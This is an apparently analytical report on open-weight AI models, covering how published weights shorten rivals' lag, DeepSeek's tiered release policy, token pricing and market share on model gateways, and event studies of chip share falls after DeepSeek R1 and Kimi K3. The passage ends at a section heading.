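The ratios in the table are Rhodium's, and the amounts of help are invented.

| Case | Computing ratio | Help from copying | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
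| Overseas chips, closed and open teachers | 6 | 4 times | 2 months |
| Strict controls, closed and open teachers | 12 | 4 times | 6 months |
| Strict controls, open teachers only | 12 | 2 times | 9 months |
| Strict controls, no copying | 12 | None | 13 months |

Doubling the computing ratio adds about three and a half months to the lag, and so does halving the help from copying. In this example, open models help followers little while they can also use closed ones, if they learn much the same things from both. After a successful crackdown on distillation, the open models alone keep the lag from growing by another three and a half months. The real numbers could be very different, partly because Rhodium compares whole countries, while the lag depends on individual companies. But the value of published weights to rivals depends on what else they can get, and American policy is now making the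 alternatives scarcer.

### Delayed and withheld weights

The cleanest way to measure the effect of publishing weights would be to compare two equally good models, one published and one kept closed, by how long other developers take to match them. If they took six months after the open model's release and seven after the closed one's, the published weights would have saved them one month. The remaining six would reflect their skill, chips and other sources of help. The comparison would have to exclude the company that made the open model, since it had the weights all along.

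Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored about as high as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, is close to such a comparison. But K2.5's weights had been public since January 2026, so a rival that wanted to match Qwen 3.6 Plus could start from K2.5. A closed model can serve as the comparison only if it is clearly better than every open one. Alibaba's own progress is also hard to interpret, because it could learn from other companies' open models and, according to the American agencies, was also distilling Claude and GPT-5.

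Developers that publish weights now often offer the model through a service first. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights of K3, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. During the wait, rivals can send questions to the model but can't build on it, so in principle the delay could help distinguish copying through a service from copying through weights. In practice, training projects take months and ordinarily vary too much for the effect of a two-week wait to be detectable.

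Meta's absence is a longer but imperfect test. Meta was the most important publisher of open weights until DeepSeek overtook it, and none of the main open-weight releases after Llama 4, in April 2025, came from Meta. Yet the average lag that Epoch AI measured was hardly longer in early 2026 than in the period up to October 2025. Other developers evidently did not depend on new weights from Meta, but they had DeepSeek's instead, so the episode can't show what would happen if every strong publisher stopped at once.

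DeepSeek may soon provide better evidence. On December 3, 2026, it published a summary of its policy on severe risks, which Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes. The company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It will test every model it intends to publish without the safeguards that protect its own service, because those safeguards don't come with the weights. For each kind of risk, it then places the model on one of three levels:

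- L1: The model is less capable than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety tests.
- L2: The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but is below the closed frontier. Publication requires further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee with at least seven members.
- L3: The model matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek will publish only if its evaluation shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's limits, and the committee must approve here too.

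These levels are based on what a release would add to what people can already download. DeepSeek is therefore most likely to delay the models that could help rivals most, those ahead of every other open model. The rule also gets looser whenever another company publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot releases a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval drops to L1 for that risk.

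Decisions under this policy could be more useful to researchers than Alibaba's. A company that keeps its best model closed for commercial reasons does so because the model is good, which makes it hard to separate the effect of withholding the model from the effect of its ability. DeepSeek might instead withhold a model with ordinary general abilities because it is too good at hacking. Researchers could then compare how fast rivals catch up with that model and with a similar one that DeepSeek published. They would need several such pairs, and there may be only one or two a year. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and Liu notes that companies may not follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

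## Whether customers and revenue move to cheaper open models

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on two marketplaces that publish such data, but customers there still spend most of their money on closed models. The leaders' revenue grew several times over while open models' share was rising. The main setback was at OpenAI, where revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026. Open models may have contributed to that by pushing down prices, but the published figures don't isolate their effect.

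### Prices per token

Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model writes. They discount cached input, which the model has processed recently and doesn't have to process again from scratch. The table shows dollar prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a general OpenAI rate card. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical million-token job with 90 percent cached input, 9 percent new input and 1 percent output.

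| Closed model | New input | Cached input | Output | Invented job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $0.92 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.46 |

Fable 5.2 is 20 percent cheaper than GPT-6 Astra for new input and output, but 43 percent cheaper on this job, because Anthropic charges a fifth as much for cached input. The calculation ignores any fee for storing text in the cache. Caching matters most to agents, which resend their earlier instructions, files and results at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that input made up 99 percent of agents' tokens in October.

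Open models are usually cheaper, but the discount varies widely. Xinhua put Kimi K3 at a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, which cost $10 for input and $50 for output. That makes K3's price a little over $3 for input and about $17 for output. The venture investor Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90 percent cheaper.

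Closed developers have also begun selling cheap models. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing. Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Both models cost less per token than K3 did at launch.

### The cost of a finished task

The price per token is a poor guide to the total bill because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Bills can also vary widely for the same model. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes that the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does on an answer, can raise the cost without changing the token price.

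AISI compared costs in its hacking tests, using the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved in every attempt, GLM-5.2 cost 60 percent less than Claude Opus 4.6 ($6.12 per task compared with $15.17). In the simulated networks, where a run used 100 million tokens, it cost 46 percent less ($46 per run compared with $85). DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, had a larger price advantage in the networks. It cost 1/71 as much as Claude Opus 4.5 per network run and 1/45 as much per solved task ($0.28 compared with $12.50).

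The $6.12 figure flatters GLM-5.2, because it covers only tasks that the model always solved. If a model sometimes fails, and the customer notices and tries again, the average cost of a success is

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose Opus 4.6 always succeeds and costs $15.17 per attempt. If checking is free, GLM-5.2 is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than 40 percent of the time. If an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, Opus 4.6 costs $35.17, and GLM-5.2 has to succeed 74 percent of the time to match it. The more a customer spends on having people check a model's work, the less it saves by using a cheaper but less reliable model.

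Retrying also doesn't help if a task is beyond the model. On AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

### Most of the tokens and a quarter of the money

OpenRouter and Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, both run gateways that let developers send requests to many models. Vercel's data for the spring and summer come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the token share reported in October comes from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

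| Gateway | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | Reported in October 2026 | Over 70% | Not given |
| OpenRouter | Early December 2025 | 31% | Not given |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | A little over 25% |

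If those OpenRouter shares are typical, a closed token costs about ten times as much as an open one. Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's earlier data that even drastic cost differences did not fully shift demand. A year later, token use has shifted to open models, but spending still has not fully followed.

Closed developers lost share in a market that was growing very fast. Spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Closed models received nearly three-quarters of the November spending, about six times what customers spent on all models in January. On Vercel's gateway, spending on closed models rose by about 30 percent in July alone, although their share fell. Since early October, however, spending on OpenRouter has not kept pace with token use, and OpenRouter suggests that customers may be managing their costs more urgently.

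The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent over the same months, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million. OpenRouter estimates that 28 percent of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper open models and 33 percent from caching, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

On Vercel's gateway, the cheapest open models mostly displaced cheap closed ones. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter. Anthropic still took 65 percent of spending. K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open models to win a noticeable share of spending, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. They therefore threaten the leaders' revenue more than DeepSeek does, even though DeepSeek handles far more tokens.

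Neither gateway represents the whole market. Vercel values every request at list price, which ignores discounts, and its July figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open. Neither company can see what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or what firms run on their own servers. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, one of the companies that host open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with the 250 trillion OpenRouter handled in a week of late November. They also note that Fireworks processed twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service, but they used OpenAI's volume from the end of March.

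A few heavy users can also dominate token counts, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating Vercel's figures as shares of the whole market. According to kcalhoon, a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on models at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 percent and Google's at 21 percent. All other providers, open or closed, shared the remaining 12 percent.

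### Firms that divide their work

Some companies now send hard tasks to closed models and routine ones to open models. The largest known example is the phone company AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 percent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has begun sending some users' requests to open models. Tinder's technology chief thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90 percent of its tasks, so it would gain little by paying more for better ones.

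Startups have gone further. Detail, which finds bugs in software, moved about 90 percent of its work from Claude and Gemini to its own customized models and GLM. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, found DeepSeek V4 about as good as Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet at sorting email and managing calendars, for a tenth of the cost. 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026) reports both cases, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Lindy then moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June.

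These savings matter to the customers but are tiny next to the leaders' revenue. If AT&T's 40 percent figure applies to tokens, the company runs about 18 billion tokens a day on open models. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a closed developer would have earned $6.6 million a year from them, about a hundredth of a percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Open models would need thousands of customers like AT&T to take a large share of that revenue.

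Most large companies were still experimenting in the summer. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, described open models as "far from the norm" in enterprise AI. The chief AI engineer of the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that open models were a top topic with clients but that he did not see them used at scale.

### The leaders' revenue and price cuts

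Anthropic's revenue grew fastest while open models were improving. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The frontier companies' combined revenue also grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, according to Todd's figures.

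Anthropic kept more than 60 percent of the spending on Vercel's gateway in every month that Vercel measured, even though it should have lost the most if customers were choosing mainly on price. Its tokens there cost 4.4 times as much in July as the average token from everyone else. It also has no very cheap model, so a customer who wants to cut costs sharply has to leave, whereas an OpenAI customer can switch to a smaller OpenAI model.

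The leaders did cut some prices. Altman said in June that cost had suddenly become a big issue, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, which it made in August and September. But on September 3 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at double the list price of its previous flagship. It charged less for the kinds of model that open models could match and more for the newest, much as Alderson's drug companies do. Anthropic has kept its Opus models at $5 and $25 since Opus 4.5. It cut the price of its top model by 20 percent with Fable 5.2, but competition from OpenAI and Google is at least as likely to be the reason as competition from open models.

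### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. In October, OpenAI reportedly expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Revenue had grown by almost 50 percent from the second quarter to the third.

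The Journal's sources mainly blamed the two flat months on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. 虎嗅 puts the model's share of API spending (what developers pay to use models in their own software) at 5.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, so it can explain only the last two weeks of that period.

OpenAI's September price cut fits the timing better. When a developer halves a price, its customers must use twice as many tokens to keep revenue the same. Open models could have reduced OpenAI's revenue this way even if no customer left, because they made it harder to keep the old price. Open models were also gaining ground quickly in those months. The Financial Times had already warned in June that customers' efforts to control costs could slow growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise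 Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026).

But open models don't easily explain the whole slowdown. Spending by individual users also fell short of OpenAI's expectations. Most of them pay for a ChatGPT subscription, which doesn't get cheaper when OpenAI cuts its prices for developers. Few are likely to replace ChatGPT with a model they host themselves, and they could more easily switch to Google's or Anthropic's apps. Forlini mentions the open-weight Ergo among OpenAI's new competitors, but Amazon released it in December, after the flat months.

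Annualized revenue is also an uncertain measure. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of customers' future use. If the annualized rate stayed at $50 billion through December, OpenAI would still take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% more than in the third. To trace the slowdown to open models, outsiders would need to know OpenAI's revenue from developers alone, how much of the shortfall came from lower prices, and where departing customers went.

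### Why many customers stay with closed models

Open models are least competitive on long tasks. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models reach tasks of eight to 12 hours about four months earlier. The estimate is based on a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for most unattended work. Companies that need a model to finish nearly every time may have to wait longer for an open one.

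Customers also buy the tools that come with a model. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 to K3 partly because of products such as Claude Code. An open-weight developer or host would have to build comparable tools to win over customers like these.

Switching models is technically easy, at least for users of gateways. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code, and heavy users route their work across more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that by November, most of the gateway's traffic ran on models less than two months old. But customers who choose a gateway want to be able to switch, so PitchBook may still be right that a bank with software built around one model would move slowly.

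Easy switching between models can also help the leaders. When Fable 5 returned in July after a three-week suspension under American export controls, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten teams using it that month had not used it before.

Security rules can favor either kind of model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible companies can get an exception. A company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Kulp found that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries for now, but Claude and ChatGPT still dominate on LaunchLemonade, a platform that serves such industries. GLM-5.2 had reached the platform's top five by July.

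### Chinese models in American companies

After K3's launch in July, shares of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft fell because investors feared that customers would switch to open models. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, called the selloff "misplaced". He did not believe that American companies, government agencies or government contractors would adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money on inference, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

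Many American companies were already using Chinese models. From February 8 until early July, these models handled more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week, peaking at 46 percent. Their share was 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026) relays these figures from CNBC. Khan's claim is wrong if it covers startups like Lindy and Detail. It could still hold for the large companies and government contractors that bring in much of the leaders' business revenue. AT&T is the best counterexample among them, but only if a good part of its open-model work runs on Chinese models rather than American ones.

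Khan could still turn out to be right if Washington restricts Chinese models. Officials were considering a ban in July when Nvidia and other companies published an open-weights letter. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it, and that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

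A later ban would affect most of the open-weight market, since seven Chinese developers account for 83 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. American customers could turn to Ergo or another American open model, but Ergo's lag is almost twice as long as K3.1 Pro's, so some would probably go back to closed models. The possibility of a ban already gives a large company a reason not to build its software around a Chinese model. That reason is weaker for a company that sends its requests through a gateway and can replace the model in an afternoon.

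## How chip shares reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

Investors in chip companies reacted to DeepSeek R1 within a week, while customers on OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway took more than a year to move most of their tokens to open models. On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Much of the selling was a response to a claim that DeepSeek had built a leading model for very little money.

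### From a technical report to a selloff

DeepSeek published V3, the base model for R1, on December 26, 2024, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million in a technical report. Specialists took notice, but few people saw V3 as a bombshell, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. R1 followed on January 20, a Monday when US stock markets were closed. That Wednesday, AI shares rose sharply after President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that he said would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the following weekend, and it passed ChatGPT to top Apple's download ranking.

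The selling began in Asia on Monday and spread to Europe and the United States. Most of the closing moves below come from a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The figures for AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC are from Understanding AI, those for Amazon and Meta are from Taboga, and those for the S&P 500 and the Dow are from NBC Connecticut (2025). Choe of the Associated Press reported the fall in Vistra, a power producer.

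| Share or index | Move on January 27, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Vistra (electricity) | −28.3% |
| Marvell (chips) | −19.1% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −17.0% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | −12% |
| AMD (chips) | −6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), 30 large chip companies | −9.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% |
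| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% |

Broadcom's fall cost its shareholders about $195 billion, according to Intuition's *DeepSeek’s market shock*. Vistra fell further than any other company in the S&P 500. Its shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected AI data centers to need huge amounts of electricity.

Yet 351 S&P 500 companies rose that day. Consumer staples gained 2.85 percent and health companies 2.19 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as AI stocks tumble* (2025). Investors were selling shares in companies that supply AI, and many evidently put the money into other shares.

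### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 for about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the computing for V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the price of the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $61 million.

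The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. That cost about $294,000 more, a number that became public only in September 2025. The cost that investors associated with R1 in January was therefore V3's.

A fair comparison is with another model's final training run. Industry insiders estimated that Meta used about 30 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. The usual dollar estimate for Llama is $170 million, about 30 times V3's cost. If both Llama estimates are right, they imply a price of almost $6 per chip-hour. The ratio in dollars is then nearly three times the ratio in chip-hours because of the assumed price of computing, not DeepSeek's methods.

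Many investors made a much less fair comparison. According to NBC Connecticut, the worry was that DeepSeek had made a competitive model for a fraction of the billions that Silicon Valley was spending. Those billions pay for experiments, many models, answering customers' requests, and data centers that companies use for years. The cost of one training run is therefore weak evidence of how much of that spending was unnecessary.

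On January 31, four days after the shares fell, SemiAnalysis published the doubts about DeepSeek's figures that Taboga cites. But even critics who thought DeepSeek had spent far more in total could accept that the final run was efficient, because DeepSeek had described in detail how it saved computing, for example by storing some numbers in eight bits instead of 16.

### Why investors read it as news about chips

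Nvidia's chips are among the largest costs of developing a model, as Kahn (2025) pointed out in Fortune on the day shares fell. Brian Jacobsen, the chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that R1 could mean lower demand for chips, less need for large data centers, and "less need for a massive build-out of power production." That reasoning explains why a power company's shares fell further than any chip designer's.

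R1 was cheap to use as well. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 for output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Investors who had expected most future chip demand to come from inference could not reassure themselves that only training had become cheaper. But the difference in the number of chips needed per answer was probably smaller than the difference in price, because OpenAI's price included its profit margin.

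The share prices of the large technology companies only partly fit this reading. Meta buys huge numbers of chips and would save money if it needed fewer, and its shares rose. Microsoft and Alphabet would save too, but they also sell access to AI models and cloud computing, and their shares fell.

### Measuring an abnormal return

Because the S&P 500 fell too, Nvidia might have lost something that day even without any news about chips. Economists use an event study to separate the two. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that normal move from what the share actually did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

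abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by one percent. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, often several months of daily returns, so that the event can't affect the estimates. For a window of several days, they add up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return.

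Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday, January 24, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. On Tuesday it gained $10.44 to close at $128.86, as the financial news service Briefing.com reported in *Stock Market Update* (2025), so Monday's close was $118.42. That is a return of −16.97 percent, on a day when the S&P 500 returned −1.46 percent. With an alpha of zero and an illustrative beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was

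−16.97 − (0 + 2 × −1.46) = −14.05 percent

By this calculation, the market accounts for about $100 billion of Nvidia's lost value, and $490 billion is left to explain.

But the calculation is biased, because Nvidia is part of the S&P 500. It made up 6.8 percent of the index on Friday, so its fall took about 1.15 percentage points off the index. The formula counts that as a general market fall and attributes part of Nvidia's loss to it. Without Nvidia, the index would have fallen by about 0.33 percent. Without Broadcom as well, it would have ended the day almost unchanged, according to *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500* (2025).

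One remedy is to use an index that weights every company equally, in which Nvidia counts for about 0.2 percent. The equal-weight S&P 500 rose 0.1 percent on January 27, according to that evening's *Stock Market Update* from Briefing.com. The table shows Nvidia's abnormal return for each benchmark and two illustrative betas.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Abnormal return, β = 1 | Abnormal return, β = 2 |
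|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.46% | −15.5% | −14.1% |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia | −0.33% | −16.6% | −16.3% |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | +0.1% | −17.1% | −17.2% |

A researcher would estimate a separate beta for each benchmark, but no reasonable choice changes the conclusion that almost all of Nvidia's fall was abnormal and that the usual benchmark understates the abnormal part by up to three percentage points.

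The harder problem is that an abnormal return includes the effect of all the company's news that day. Researchers normally average over many events on different dates, so unrelated news cancels out. R1 has only one date, and adding hundreds of companies doesn't help if the same unrelated news affected all of them. Taboga therefore reports only raw price changes and declines to treat them as the effect of R1, partly because the fall came during earnings season.

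### Which companies gained

The largest event study of the episode, Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), looks mainly at companies that might use AI. It covers 3,474 listed American companies over the six trading days from January 21 to 28. Its abnormal returns are adjusted for the market, company size, and share price relative to book value. Zhao counted a company as exposed to generative AI if the subject came up on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. The 733 exposed companies gained about 1.2 percent relative to similar companies in the same industries. Given their combined value of $16.7 trillion, that gain is worth roughly $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

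Zhao examined model providers and hardware companies separately and found an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent. Those that had talked about generative AI on their calls did worse than the rest. Investors seem to have expected cheaper AI to move profits from the companies that supply it to the companies that use it.

The six days Zhao studied include the Stargate announcement, which could also have lifted companies interested in AI. The exposed companies still did better when Zhao used only January 24, 27 and 28. They continued to do better over the following month, so brief excitement does not fully explain their gain. Companies that had mentioned only older kinds of AI did not gain.

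It is unclear whether investors valued R1's open weights or only its low cost. Zhao found larger gains among small, young and financially constrained companies, which fits either explanation. The gains were also larger among companies with more to lose from a leak, such as those that spend heavily on research. This points more directly to open weights, which let a company keep its data on its own servers. There is no similar evidence for chip shares. A closed model with the same reported training cost might have caused a similar fall.

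Chip and server companies in China gained after R1's release. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 Chinese AI companies, using 120 earlier trading days to estimate their normal returns. Over the 20 trading days after the release, 38 companies that supply computing had an average cumulative abnormal return of 28.7 percent, compared with -1.4 percent for 99 companies that make AI applications. Li suggests that investors still saw a large shortage of computing in China. If R1 had simply convinced investors that AI needed fewer chips, these suppliers should have fallen along with Nvidia.

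Li's results for the whole sample are fragile. From the release to ten trading days later, the 152 companies gained 5.9 percent relative to an index of 300 large Chinese companies, but only 1.1 percent relative to a broader index. Over 20 days, they gained 3.6 percent relative to the first index but lost 4.2 percent relative to the broader one. Li also counts each company once for every day in the window, which turns 152 observations into 1,672 and makes the results look more certain than they are. Counting each company only once would divide the ten-day test statistic by 3.3, and the 1.1 percent gain would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The computing companies' gain would still be distinguishable from zero after that correction, but Li did not test it against the broader index.

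Two smaller studies support the view that R1 was bad news for American chip companies. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) finds that their shares fell significantly and that the effect was stronger on specialized AI companies than on large ones. In *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns*, Adelabu and Popoola (2026) studied daily swings in the shares of Nvidia, AMD and Intel from 2015 to March 2025. They found that bad news about AI, such as DeepSeek's arrival as a competitor, increased the swings more than good news did, and that volatility spread especially between Nvidia and AMD.

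A reaction this large was unusual for a model release. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared companies whose shares tend to rise with AI use with those whose shares do not. The first group outperformed the second by 1.7 percent over five days around releases by frontier developers, or by 0.9 percent after adjusting for common influences on share prices. Other developers' releases had weaker effects.

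### Why the fall came a week late

Chip shares reacted to DeepSeek more slowly than they should have in theory, since share prices are supposed to reflect public information almost at once. By January 27, V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Taboga dates the main price moves to January 24 to 27, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses of R1 had circulated. Few investors can judge a technical report on their own, and DeepSeek's claims about R1 mattered much more once other people had tried the model and found that it worked.

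American searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the release date, climbed all week and peaked on January 28, according to Zhao. The app's popularity drew some of this attention, but so did the fall in chip shares. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how interest in R1 spread on a social network, cites Nvidia's loss as one reason for dating peak public attention to January 27. Rising attention may have triggered the selling, but the height of the peak is not evidence that it did.

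The Stargate announcement may also have delayed the reaction. It came the day after R1's release and seemed to promise more chip orders. Investors' buying that Wednesday raised the prices of AI shares, so they fell from a higher level the next Monday.

Understanding AI offered a different explanation, that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan. Trump announced the plan later that Monday, and Nvidia and TSMC shares did not fall again afterward, which would make sense if traders already knew. The author admits that he can't prove this.

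The pattern of losses fits the tariff theory poorly. TSMC makes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, but AMD fell only about a third as much. Apple also depends on TSMC, and its shares rose. Vistra's shares fell too, though it sells electricity and had little to fear from a tariff on chips. A leak might have added to TSMC's fall, but expectations of lower AI spending explain the losses in both chip and electricity shares much better. The week's delay probably reflects the time investors needed to understand and believe the news.

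### The rebound and what it proves

Nvidia's 8.8 percent gain on Tuesday recovered 43 percent of Monday's loss in dollars per share, leaving the shares almost 10 percent below Friday's close. Other chip companies recovered less, and the SOX rose only 1.1 percent after falling 9.2 percent. Nvidia did not close above its January 24 level until June 2025. A sharp market-wide fall in early April, after Trump announced broad tariffs, interrupted the recovery.

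*Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported on Tuesday that many on Wall Street immediately thought investors had overreacted. Morningstar's analyst kept his estimate of Nvidia's value at $130 a share (Colello, 2025, *Nvidia*). He doubted that the leading cloud companies and AI developers would pause their plans, although he saw a risk that they might. By his estimate, Nvidia was almost 10 percent too expensive on Friday and about 9 percent too cheap on Monday, so about half of the fall corrected the earlier overpricing.

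The later recovery doesn't prove that Monday's price was wrong, because a share price reflects how likely investors think different outcomes are. Suppose Nvidia's shares would be worth $150 if demand for AI chips stayed strong and $70 if it collapsed. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of collapse would pay $142. If R1 raises that estimate to 40 percent, the investor would pay only $118. The example is invented, but $142 and $118 are close to Nvidia's actual prices on Friday and Monday. If demand then stays strong, the shares rise to $150, even though 40 percent may have been a sensible estimate on the day.

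Investors made a mistake only if they misread information they already had. The most likely misreading was comparing the cost of one training run with the industry's whole budget, since DeepSeek had stated in its own report that the $5.576 million left out earlier research. Nvidia's rising sales over the following year are weaker evidence of a mistake, because investors could not have seen them on January 27.

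## How chip shares reacted to Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in chip shares in July 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) lost 21 percent that month, its worst month since October 2008. The index was already far below its June record when Moonshot announced K3, and it recovered its losses since the announcement within a week. Many reports still named K3 among the causes of the fall, and the model led to talk of a second DeepSeek shock, eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1.

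Moonshot announced K3 on the morning of July 16, US time, and promised the weights by July 27, according to *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026). It was already night in East Asia, so some reports date the launch to July 17. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, but it was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the price of K2.6. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, R1's price per token had been about a 27th of o1-preview's.

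K3 surprised investors mainly by how early it came. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months. K3 cast doubt on investors' assumption that American companies could stay ahead by spending more on computing.

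### What fell on July 17

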